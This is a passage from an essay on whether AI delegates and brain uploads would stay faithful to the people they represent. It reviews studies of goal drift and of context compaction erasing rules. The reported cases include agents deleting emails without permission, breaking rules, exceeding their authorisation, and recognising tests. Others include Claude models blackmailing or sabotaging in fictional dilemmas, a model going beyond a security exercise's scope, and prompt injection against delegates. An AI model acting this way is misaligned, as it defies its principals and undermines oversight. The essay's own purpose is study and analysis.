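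Participants' own budgets also changed, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after being represented. Some of this movement would probably have happened anyway, because people who divide up a budget twice rarely give identical answers. The 1.5-point difference is more informative, and suggests that people who sat out the debate reconsidered only slightly less than those who took part. Low and colleagues had asked whether delegated deliberation can change the people it represents at all, and this is some evidence that it can.

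Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but some missed taking part themselves. One wrote of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another felt that their agent "was steamrolled". Others were glad to have a representative because they had struggled to keep up with the AIs in direct discussion. People with less cooperative agents tended to be happier about being represented, which gives people a second reason to ask for a stubborn agent.

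More accurate agents might not have satisfied people who wanted to join the discussion themselves. When the researchers accounted for how accurately people thought their agents had spoken for them, the preference for direct discussion hardly shrank.

People may not be reliable judges of how accurately an AI agent represents them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK build agents to represent them on household energy. The participants corrected the agents' descriptions of them and tested the agents on practice questions. Ten of the 12 later agreed strongly that their agent represented them well. But when Fell put new questions to both the people and their agents, agreement between their answers ranged from nearly complete to almost none.

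People sometimes gave neutral answers, but the agents never did, and the agents were more likely to express strong views. On a proposal to slow down electric car charging when renewable power was scarce, whenever an agent and the person it represented clearly disagreed, the agent was in favour and the person against. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents wrote about the benefits to the grid.

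Fell calls the design process an "overtrust engine". People saw their agents improve on the practice questions but never saw the answers to the new ones. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds to match it, which makes an agent look more faithful even though the agent hasn't changed. Twelve people are too few to show how common this is, and people's answers to unfamiliar questions are unstable anyway. Still, a high satisfaction score is weak evidence that an agent represents someone accurately.

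### What a fast delegate would have to do differently

These tests measure how well an agent represents someone at one moment. In the study of 746 people, the agent asked three questions and then sent three messages, most of them 5 to 15 words long. Habermolt's agents have averaged 15 opinions, but at s = 1,000, a delegate that cast 500 votes per subjective year would pass that number in about a quarter of an hour.

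Not much depended on the results, either, so nobody stood to gain much by corrupting the agents. The budgets contained no money, and the agents in the DeepMind study had no authority to accept or reject a proposal on anyone's behalf. Real delegates would attract attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI will read. Delegates are exposed to these attacks because they have to read what other delegates write. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis examines how such attacks can push an AI-written consensus towards the attacker's view.

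The biggest difference between today's AI representatives and fast delegates is that today's representatives have had people available to help them. On Habermolt, the most distinctive opinions came from agents that had just interviewed their users about the topic. A fast delegate could seldom do that, so it would have to rely mostly on its notes, as Habermolt's agents do when their users are away.

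## Would an AI delegate keep to its mandate over a very long run?

A delegate that works from its notes for decades has to keep those notes and go on acting on them. Suppose a principal has told it to bargain over pension rules but never to accept a cut. It could still end up voting for one in four ways:

- It loses the instruction. Its record of the talks grows too long to use, so it replaces the record with a summary, and the summary leaves out the ban on cuts.
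- Recent events outweigh the instruction. The ban is still in its notes, but so are thirty years of minutes in which it traded small cuts for other things, and it carries on as before.
- It reinterprets the instruction. The assembly replaces pensions with "lifetime income accounts", and the delegate decides that a smaller account isn't a cut.
- It never adopted the instruction. It behaved well in its developers' tests for some other reason, which no longer applies.

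Better record-keeping would help a delegate that forgets, but would do nothing for a delegate that was never trying to comply.

### Steps and summaries instead of years

Nobody has run an AI agent for close to a subjective century, and the phrase has no exact meaning for an agent built on a language model. Subjective time assumes a mind that thinks continuously and carries its experience forward. A language model processes the text it is given, writes more and stops. Its weights usually stay the same however long the agent works, so it can draw on earlier parts of the run only if the agent's software puts them back into its input. Researchers can instead count the agent's steps, each roughly one round of replies or actions, and the number of times it has shortened its own record, which engineers call context compaction.

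These counts can represent very different numbers of years, depending on the conversion method. A person who talked through every waking hour would produce about 70 million tokens a year. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 can read 1 million tokens at once. An agent that wrote as much as that person would fill that limit about 70 times a year, or 7,000 times a century. But in one drift experiment, each step represents a business quarter, so 30 steps cover seven and a half years of a company's life, although the agents did far less than seven years' work.

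### When the record outweighs the mandate

In that experiment, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had AI agents manage the investments of a fictional hedge fund. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model sees at every step, told them to maximise profit. The profitable stocks and the environmentally friendly ones were different, so the agents couldn't serve both goals. Along the way they received emails from stakeholders who were worried about the environment, and praise if they started to give in. The researchers measured drift at each step as

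drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget.

An agent's score is the fraction of its budget that is in the wrong stocks, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Only current holdings count, so an agent that strays can get back to 0.

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, drifted. Seven newer models and variants from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

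The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and had them continue it for ten steps. The system prompt still told them to maximise profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason at length before acting, usually identified the right goal but had difficulty pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it.

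GPT-5.1 was also the only model to recover consistently in a harder version, where the agent had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini again did the first part badly, and the other models took over from its record. Most of them invested each quarter's new money correctly but didn't sell old stocks when they should have. A political delegate with this fault would vote correctly on every new bill but leave bad earlier agreements in place.

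These results suggest that upgrading the model behind a drifting delegate might not stop the drift if the new model takes over the old one's files.

An agent can also follow its own past behavior too closely. In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept acting as before. A delegate might likewise keep acting on its principal's old view of pensions after the principal had changed their mind. Menon and colleagues note that agents that resist drift more may also be harder to correct.

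The takeover had much less effect when the agents ranked patients in a simulated emergency room, where only Qwen3 noticeably followed the inherited pattern. Each experiment used only five or ten runs per model, and the two goals always clearly conflicted. Still, models that had resisted direct pressure for 30 steps showed inherited drift within ten.

### How agents forget

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When an agent's record approaches this limit, its software usually has the model summarise it, a step called compaction, and the agent continues from the summary. The next compaction summarises that summary and whatever has happened since. Tirmazi and colleagues explain that the full record often stays in storage, but that going back to it for every request would cost too much. They estimate that condensing an 800,000-token history to 100,000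 tokens with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. To minds at s = 1,000, the agent would be absent for 18 days.

Rules disappear quickly under this process. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, took 20 sets of standing instructions that programmers had written for AI agents. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress each set by half, five times in a row, with orders to keep every safety rule word for word. After one round 53% of the safety rules survived, and after five rounds 10%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 19–42% for a single round across four model families, which conflicts with its own table.)

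Only 4% of the rules would have survived if every round had been as destructive as the first. The model instead kept about two thirds of the remaining rules in each later round, so some rules are more durable than others. But a delegate that compacted its record 70 times a year would go through five rounds in less than a month of its own time.

Prohibitions are among the instructions most likely to be left out when a session is summarized. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions that people gave coding agents in 44 real sessions. The next summary of the session left out 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch.

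Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also recover its goal from the half-finished program, but a ban may appear only in the text that the summary replaces. A delegate in constitutional talks could work out the purpose of the talks from the draft constitution, but the draft wouldn't show that the delegate had to consult its principal about religious freedom.

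The losses also accumulate. In long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average, the tenth nearly two and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the models were explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist. Models varied widely. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted half a rule on average, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

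A missing rule doesn't always lead to a breach. When agents cheated in these tasks, they began before the first compaction, so forgetting can't have started the cheating. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a clear effect in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the 30 to 13, which suggests that a summary describing the job as "delete these emails" can outweigh a fresh reminder.

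The kind of rule matters as well. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks in which somebody eventually asked the agent to break a rule. No model broke the rule while it was in view, but after one compaction they broke it 30% of the time. The rate rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 points for norms instilled in training, such as protecting secrets. A principal's mandate would consist mostly of rules that no developer had trained into the model.

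Recent models still lose useful information in compaction. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes tasks that agents have completed, compacts the record partway through and checks whether an agent can still finish them. The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 5, finished 68.5% of the time, and the average was 56.7%.

### A mandate stored outside the summary

Forgetting may be the easiest of these problems to fix, because the mandate doesn't have to go through the summary at all. Chen gave three models the same company rules in different places and measured how much more often they broke them after compaction:

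| Where the agent received the rule | Increase in violations, percentage points |
|---|---|
| System message, which the software carries over unchanged | 0 |
| Instruction from the user | 50 |
| Entry in the agent's memory | 45 |
| Document returned by a tool | 33 |

When Chen had the software reinsert the rule after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens, violations returned to zero. Wang and colleagues automated more of the process. A small model read each user message and copied any lasting constraint to a separate list, which the software attached to every later summary. The list kept more than 90% of the constraints. On a test with two possible answers, agents with the list complied 93–96% of the time, compared with about 54% without it, which is little better than guessing.

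The principal's answers should also fit in the delegate's context window. A principal who answers twelve questions a day would give about 2,200 answers in half a calendar year, which is 500 subjective years for the delegate at s = 1,000. At 50 tokens each, those answers would take up about a tenth of a million-token window.

Recognising which sentences belong on the list is harder. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the example "the patient is allergic to penicillin", which is phrased as a fact but works as a prohibition. GPT-5.4-mini recognised only 62% of safety rules phrased as facts, but all of those phrased in three other ways. A method that tested whether removing a sentence would make some action unsafe raised the 62% to 90%. Similarly, a principal interviewed about land reform might mention that their grandparents lost a farm to it, and feel that they had given an instruction.

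Agents also have to use what is stored. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, kept an agent's plan in a separate store and used ordinary program code to enforce it. The agent never abandoned its plan with this store in place, but without it, the agent abandoned the plan it would otherwise have followed at essentially every step. This comes from a few runs of one game, and the agents never completed a level, so sticking to a plan didn't make them any good at the task.

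### When the meaning changes

Repeated summarising can alter an instruction without deleting it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a mild preference that grows stronger with each rewriting, until the agent does something the user wouldn't want. Storing the principal's exact words would prevent this, but the agent could still end up applying them to things the principal never considered.

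Even small ambiguities in instructions can matter. GPT-5-mini struggled to recover from an inherited record unless Menon and colleagues' system prompt spelled out that the whole budget, including stocks the fund already held, had to serve the goal. The instructions were only 40 steps old, and the simulated stock market had not fundamentally changed.

A delegate that refused to reinterpret anything would also fail its principal. If "lifetime income accounts" replaced pensions, a delegate that ignored them because its mandate mentioned only pensions would follow the wording but fail to protect the principal's income. Storing reasons alongside the rules would help. For example, "Never accept a cut, because I can't go back to work" gives the delegate a way to judge the new accounts. After enough changes, though, the principal's reasons may support several readings, and only the principal can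 settle which is faithful.

### Two models of drift

The simplest way to think about a very long run is to assume that a delegate has a constant chance, p, of failing in each subjective year, and that the failure is permanent. The chance that it is still faithful after n years is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of lasting failure | Faithful after 20 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
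| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |

At s = 1,000, 500 subjective years take six calendar months. To have a 90% chance of staying faithful that long, a delegate would have to fail no more than about once per 4,700 subjective years of work. Nobody could establish such a low rate from tests that last 30 steps.

Nobody knows p for any real agent, and it probably isn't constant. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, discusses a test in which AI agents ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to the context window filling up. Sudden, lasting breakdowns fit the formula better than a gradual loss of accuracy would, but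 they are hard to predict from a delegate's earlier good conduct.

If delegates differed in their failure rates, more of them would stay faithful over the long run. Suppose half never failed and the other half failed at 2% a year. The average rate would start at 1%, but about half would still be faithful after 500 years, compared with 0.7% if every delegate failed at 1% a year. But p might rise over time as the mandate becomes harder to apply and rivals learn how to exploit the delegate.

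The other model allows the delegate to notice its mistakes and correct them. Let d be its distance from the mandate. Suppose that each year it removes a share c of its existing deviation and picks up a new deviation e:

d next year = (1 − c) × d + e.

If a delegate starts with no deviation from its mandate, adds e units of deviation a year and corrects a fraction c of the total each year, its deviation will never exceed e/c. If it adds one unit a year and corrects a fifth, its deviation levels off at 5 units. Without correction, it would reach 500 units after 500 years.

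Christiano has argued that a corrigible agent, meaning one that wants its principal to be able to correct it, would tend to become more corrigible over time and to recover from small lapses. Such an agent has a reason to find and repair its own faults, including faults in its corrigibility. If he is right, developers don't need to make a delegate perfect at the start, only corrigible enough for this self-repair to work.

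The argument works only if the delegate can recognise its errors. A delegate that has lost the ban on pension cuts can't tell when it is breaking it. One that has reinterpreted the ban will judge its conduct by the new reading and find nothing to correct. Rivals will also look for the push that gets the ball over the edge, rather than supplying small, random ones. A delegate outside the bowl might resist correction, and then the constant-chance model applies again, with p as the yearly chance of going over the edge.

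Tests of today's agents give some support to both sides. GPT-5.1 repaired the drift it inherited, as Christiano's argument would predict, but several models identified the right goal and still didn't return to it. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models gradually lost their trained manner during long coding sessions, and that compaction didn't reliably restore it, but a single exchange reminding them of their role did. The reminder had to come from outside the agent, and it also made models more compliant in general, so it may not have repaired the underlying drift.

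### What resets gain

A reset replaces a running delegate with an earlier saved and checked state. Suppose that resets happen every T subjective years and always restore a faithful delegate. The average share of time it spends faithful is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵀ) / (p × T).

With p = 1%, this gives:

| Time between resets | Calendar time at s = 1,000 | Average share of time faithful |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.8 days | 98% |
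| 20 years | 7.3 days | 91% |
| 100 years | 36.5 days | 63% |
| No reset in 500 years | 6 months | 20% |

Weekly resets would therefore make a poor delegate fairly good on average, but the chance of at least one failure over 500 years would still be 99.3%. Of the 25 terms of 20 years each, four or five would include a failure. A reset also can't cancel a treaty that an unfaithful delegate has already signed, so one bad term could matter more than all the good ones.

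A perfect reset would erase everything the delegate had learned, including who had kept their promises. Its opponents would remember the last 20 years, and it wouldn't. The principal could give it the old delegate's files, but then it would be in the same position as the models that took over GPT-4o-mini's record. A compromise would be to pass on only facts that someone had checked, such as the texts of agreements and the votes cast, and leave out the old delegate's reasoning. (Deciding when to reset, and on what evidence, is a problem for whoever supervises the delegate.)

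### Copies that fail together

A principal could also run several copies and follow the majority. With p = 1%, one delegate has an 18% chance of having failed after 20 years. If copies failed independently, the chance that a majority had failed would be about 9% with three copies and under 5% with five. But if all the copies have the same flaw and meet the same situation, they fail together, and the chance stays at 18% however many there are.

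Current agents look much closer to the second case. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that go beyond what a user has authorised, for example in the data or tools they use, and reports four runs of each task. Tasks that produced a breach at least once did so in 83–86% of runs on average. If breaches were rare accidents, that figure would be close to 25%, because most of the affected tasks would have shown a breach in only one of their four runs.

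Combining models from different companies might help, unless they share other software, such as the model that writes their summaries. Chen had models act on summaries written by other models, and found that which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% of the time with DeepSeek's. Three different delegates that all relied on one company's summaries could therefore lose the same clause of their mandates at the same time.

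Shared flaws also endanger the public as a whole. If a million people's delegates each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, about 10,000 people lose their representation that year, and the other 990,000 can still outvote the failed delegates. If the delegates all share a single flaw that has a 1% yearly chance of appearing, most years pass without a failure, but when the flaw appears, everyone loses their representation at once.

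### Can anyone check that the mandate was adopted?

These calculations all assume that the delegate starts out faithful. If the chance of that is a, the chance that it is still faithful after n years is a × (1 − p)ⁿ. Resets can't raise this chance above a, because they also restore any flaw in the saved state.

Good behaviour in training is weak evidence of the values a model has adopted. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. Two delegates trained on the same examples of loyal voting might likewise vote differently on a bill unlike any of those examples.

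*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can also improve on a test without improving much elsewhere. The test used fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, with examples of the AI behaving well, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data reduced it to about 1%. But training on dilemmas that resembled the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

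They had more success with conversations in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas. Training on these produced the same improvement on the test with 1/28 as much data, and the resulting model also did better in an audit. This is encouraging for delegates, which will constantly meet situations that their developers didn't foresee, and it further supports giving them a principal's reasons as well as rules. But in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

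Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to argue that a current model is safe enough to use, and it comes from the model's developer. One of its claims is that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, hidden misalignment that is present in every setting. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

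The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it removed nothing. The review also concerned catastrophes, and a delegate could serve its principal badly for centuries without causing one. The reviewers were reassured by the absence of capabilities that a delegate would need to compete in fast politics.

Tests are becoming harder to interpret because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Good conduct in a test can't establish that such a model would behave the same way when it thinks the stakes are real, though it might. Anthropic's own report acknowledges, as a limitation of its case, that models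 may recognise tests more often than it believes. A test setting doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the earlier Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a security exercise in nine of 43 runs, and affected real people and organisations.

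## Would an uploaded representative stay loyal, and what would it be owed?

An upload of the principal starts with the principal's values, so nobody has to wonder whether training gave it the right ones. But those values may change, and the upload may also be a person, in which case the principal would have obligations to it.

### Where brain emulation stands

Nobody is close to uploading a human. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into recording a living brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and running a model built from both. The cost of reconstructing one neuron for a wiring map has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original map of the worm *C. elegans* to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Recording is further behind, as no method has captured individual spikes from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at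 once, even in a worm. Nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation would need.

In September 2026, Google Research and the HHMI Janelia research campus released a map of a male fruit fly's nervous system with more than 166,000 neurons. According to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026), developers soon used the map to play Doom. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examines these demonstrations and concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". The simulation that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had learned one track and couldn't play others. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human emulation is "likely a few decades away". AI might shorten that time, but much of the missing data has to come from experiments on living brains.

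Today's mapping methods also require a dead brain, which technicians preserve chemically and cut into very thin slices. If the first human uploads come from similar methods, as Robin Hanson expects in *The Age of Em*, the original person won't be alive to represent, though the upload could still act for somebody else.

Some products may only look like uploads. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. A true emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't. A diary-trained delegate running at high speed would soon be dealing with politics that the diary never mentions.

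### A copy that lives a century in five weeks

Suppose scanning becomes harmless and a principal aged 40 appoints a copy that runs at s = 1,000. On the first morning, they agree about everything. After fifteen days, the copy has lived half its life since it was made. After six months, it has lived 500 years on its own and shares only about 7% of its life with the principal.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists reasons people's values change: their physical condition, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Engineers might be able to protect an upload from hunger and ageing, but it would still face social pressure and new arguments, nearly all from other fast minds.

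The copy's interests would also differ from the principal's from the first day, because each wants a long and comfortable life for itself.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, become inflexible with experience, so within a few subjective centuries an upload could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. On The Jim Rutt Show, he put retirement at roughly one subjective century. At s = 1,000, a career of one to three subjective centuries lasts five to sixteen weeks, so a principal would need 13 to 40 delegates in succession during a four-year electoral term.

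The argument that uploads grow rigid with age relies on analogy, since no human brain has run for much longer than 120 years. It also concerns competitiveness, and the effect on loyalty could go either way. A rigid mind is less likely to change its values, but it may also fail to see that "lifetime income accounts" are pensions under another name. Hanson expects older uploads to lie less, prefer peace and trust others more, though that trust could be a weakness in a negotiator.

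### The young Russian and his wife

Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who fears this kind of change. Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) reproduces part of the case. The Russian will inherit vast estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to consent. He wants her to think that he will "cease to exist" if he loses his ideals.

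The case comes from a discussion of promising in *Reasons and Persons*. *Parfit and the Russians* presents it as an example of how Parfit's account of personal identity affects our moral concepts. If the wife believes her husband, the middle-aged man can't release her from the promise, because she made it to someone else.

Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological. He distinguished connectedness, meaning direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, from continuity, which needs only an overlapping chain of such links. A 500-year-old upload would be continuous with the person who was scanned, but the two might have few direct connections left. In an earlier paper, *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit argued that if survival is a less deep fact than people assume, and can hold to a reduced degree, then moral principles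 that rely on it may become weaker or apply to new cases. An upload's duty to keep the promises its principal made before the scan might likewise weaken as the connections disappear.

Delegation differs from Parfit's case because the principal is still alive, only a few months older, and can say what they want, whereas the young Russian disappears into the middle-aged one.

### When copy and original disagree

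The principal seems to have a better claim to decide than the upload, because the vote is theirs and they have to live under the result. An upload that has come to oppose its mandate could say so or resign, as a lawyer might, but it would have no right to cast the principal's vote according to its own opinions.

An upload that disagrees with its principal can argue that its view should still count. An instructed delegate has to guess what its principal would think after following a debate for decades, while the upload is a version of the principal that has followed it for that long. If the upload now thinks the principal is wrong about pensions, that is evidence about what the principal would conclude with more time. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from a single life spent among software minds, in which the upload had its own interests at stake and rivals trying to win it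 over.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs that a mind's values have drifted, as opposed to responding properly to new facts:

- Its new aims plainly contradict values that it once stated clearly.
- An earlier version, on hearing a fair summary of the new view, is confident that it breaks a rule they never wanted broken.
- Its conclusions depend on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

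The second test can mislead, because a short summary can make a good decision sound terrible. The third suggests an experiment that people can't do on themselves. The principal could make ten copies on the same day and give them different postings. If all ten came back opposed to the principal's pension policy, the arguments were probably good. If the copies posted with insurers opposed it and those posted with trade unions didn't, the people they worked with had probably changed them. But a weakness in the principal's character could mislead all ten in the same way, so even a unanimous result would only be a reason for the principal to reconsider. The experiment might also take ten subjective centuries of computing.

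### Preserving a mind's values

Storing an upload's original values is easier than making a running upload keep them. Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values without loss and to build institutions that pursue them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The lossless storage relies on digital error correction. In the simplest version, a computer keeps several copies of each bit and uses the majority value. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 times with three copies and about once in 2 billion with eleven. Similar methods protect calculations, and the extra hardware they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

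A stored mind would preserve far more than a written mandate. A future institution could start up a saved upload and ask it about a dilemma that a new technology has created, which nobody can do with the people who wrote the Bible.

Error correction ensures that a program runs correctly, but an upload can change its mind while running correctly. Finnveden and colleagues make the same point about AI. A mind has to learn in order to act in the world, and if its values are mixed up with everything else it knows, as human values seem to be, learning may change them.

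The institution they describe already dominates the world, so it can accept slow, expensive safeguards and stop anyone from using less careful minds. An ordinary delegate, such as a pensioner's, would have to compete with those minds.

### Short lives and shared loyalties

If experience changes an upload's values, engineers can limit how much it experiences. In *The Age of Em*, "spurs" do most of the work. These are copies that start fresh each working day and end or retire when it finishes. At s = 1,000, a 12-hour working day takes 43 seconds of real time. Hanson estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but they give up the chance to learn from their work. A principal could have a new copy of themselves read a briefing on each bill, vote and stop, or have one copy serve for years and then return to its saved state.

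Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of related uploads whose members would sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. He calls these groups superorganisms. They could keep their aims stable as follows:

1. Someone saves an upload with suitable motives, which all its copies share at first.
2. Testers put copies through psychological tests and staged situations, and examine their software directly.
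3. Each working copy agrees in advance to deletion after a limited time, before its values can diverge.
4. A fresh copy from the same saved state replaces it.

The members might accept this because they think psychological similarity is what matters in survival, and a near-identical copy will carry on. They might also accept it as a soldier accepts death for a country. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies.

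Principals can find out in advance whether their copy would agree to be deleted, because it starts with their attitudes. Someone who wouldn't agree to deletion tonight for the sake of a pension policy will produce a copy that won't agree either. That principal would have to appoint an upload of a more willing person, and would lose the advantage of a delegate that shares all their convictions.

Companies and states wouldn't have this problem, since they could choose willing people from the whole population. Shulman expects groups that can copy and delete members freely to be so much more productive that they would dominate an unregulated market. He adds that a government could use billions of such copies as soldiers, police and officials, either to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to keep a totalitarian one in place permanently. This would widen the advantage that Kulveit expects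 organisations to have over ordinary people.

### Loyalty without learning

A copy that never changes will never discover that its principal was wrong. In 1774, when Burke addressed the electors of Bristol, the city's merchants were deeply involved in the slave trade. If one of them had been able to appoint a copy of himself and reset it every evening, the copy would have heard the case against slavery many thousands of times. But each reset would have erased what it heard, so it would still be voting for the trade today.

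Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that methods for preventing drift would also prevent changes people might welcome, such as those that come from reflection. They note that even an incoherent set of values could remain stable if an institution stopped its members from doing philosophy. A more cautious institution might halt technological progress to avoid new dilemmas that could test its values. They hope few people would want this.

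Another weakness of short-lived copies is that each knows only what its briefing contains. A fresh copy of the principal, asked to vote on an assembly that has been changing for two subjective centuries, depends entirely on whoever explains those centuries to it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking several copies, giving each a different account, and letting them compare what they were told and advise on how to brief the next ones. This would reduce the briefer's power but not remove it.

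A principal could fix some matters and leave others open. For example, the delegate might be free to learn better ways of protecting a pension but not to decide that the pension doesn't matter. This works for changes of method, but the merchant was wrong about his goals, and the young Russian feared a change in his. In both cases, an observer would have to judge whether the later view came from better reasons or from something like greed. The young Russian asked his wife to treat any change as a loss, but he might have done better to ask her to hear his reasons first.

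### Consent and willing servants

A delegate's interests may matter morally, apart from any threat they pose to its loyalty. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that a sufficiently accurate brain emulation would be conscious, and that two beings with the same functioning and the same experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Some philosophers, including John Searle, deny that running the right program is enough for a mind. But an upload would remember the principal's childhood and would presumably insist that it was a person, giving the same reasons the principal would. The case that AI delegates have moral status is weaker. Bostrom and Shulman say it isn't obvious whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to any degree.

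They think nobody should make a delegate work without its informed consent if it can give it. An upload would remember agreeing to the job before the scan, but the person who was scanned doesn't have to do the job, and the upload faces a century of committee meetings. It seems fairer to ask the upload again once it knows it is the upload, and to let it resign later.

Even real consent may not be enough. Bostrom and Shulman give two reasons:

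- Someone may have engineered the consent, by building a mind that agrees to anything, including misery.
- An unusually compliant person could be copied on a huge scale to meet demand, creating an exploited underclass. If a firm interviews a thousand candidates and makes a million copies of the one who asks for least, all million have consented, but only because the firm chose the candidate least likely to refuse.

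They therefore propose that people shouldn't create minds likely to be miserable, even minds that would approve of their own creation. But they don't think it is generally wrong to design an AI with particular motives.

In *Designing People to Serve*, the philosopher Steve Petersen defends a strong version of that last claim. He argues that it could be permissible to create an artificial person who sincerely wants to do our chores, since nobody chooses their own basic desires and the designer doesn't override the wishes of anyone who already exists. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza are more restrictive. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, they argue that an AI with humanlike moral status should be able to appreciate its own worth and be free to explore values other than those its makers gave it. One of their examples is a conscious space probe designed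 to want to die on a scientific mission into the Sun.

Petersen's defence is weakest for uploads, because an upload has wishes before anyone edits it. Finnveden and colleagues raise the possibility of making emulations more wholeheartedly devoted to a goal and less prone to drift, but this would override those wishes. Schwitzgebel and Garza's requirement creates a different difficulty, since a delegate free to explore other values may decide that it no longer shares its principal's. A right to resign would reduce the conflict. The delegate could change its mind about the cause without betraying it, and the principal would lose an experienced negotiator but keep the vote.

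### Does it harm a copy to end or reset it?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most uploads to think of ending a short-lived copy as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as death. Shulman says that replacing an upload with last night's copy is like waking with no memory of a night of carousing.

Shulman and Bostrom note that the copy would be psychologically mature but only hours old, and could live for a very long time if someone paid for the hardware. They argue that if it is bad to die young, and unfair to do so when others live on, the copy may have an especially strong claim to more time or some other compensation. They leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one.

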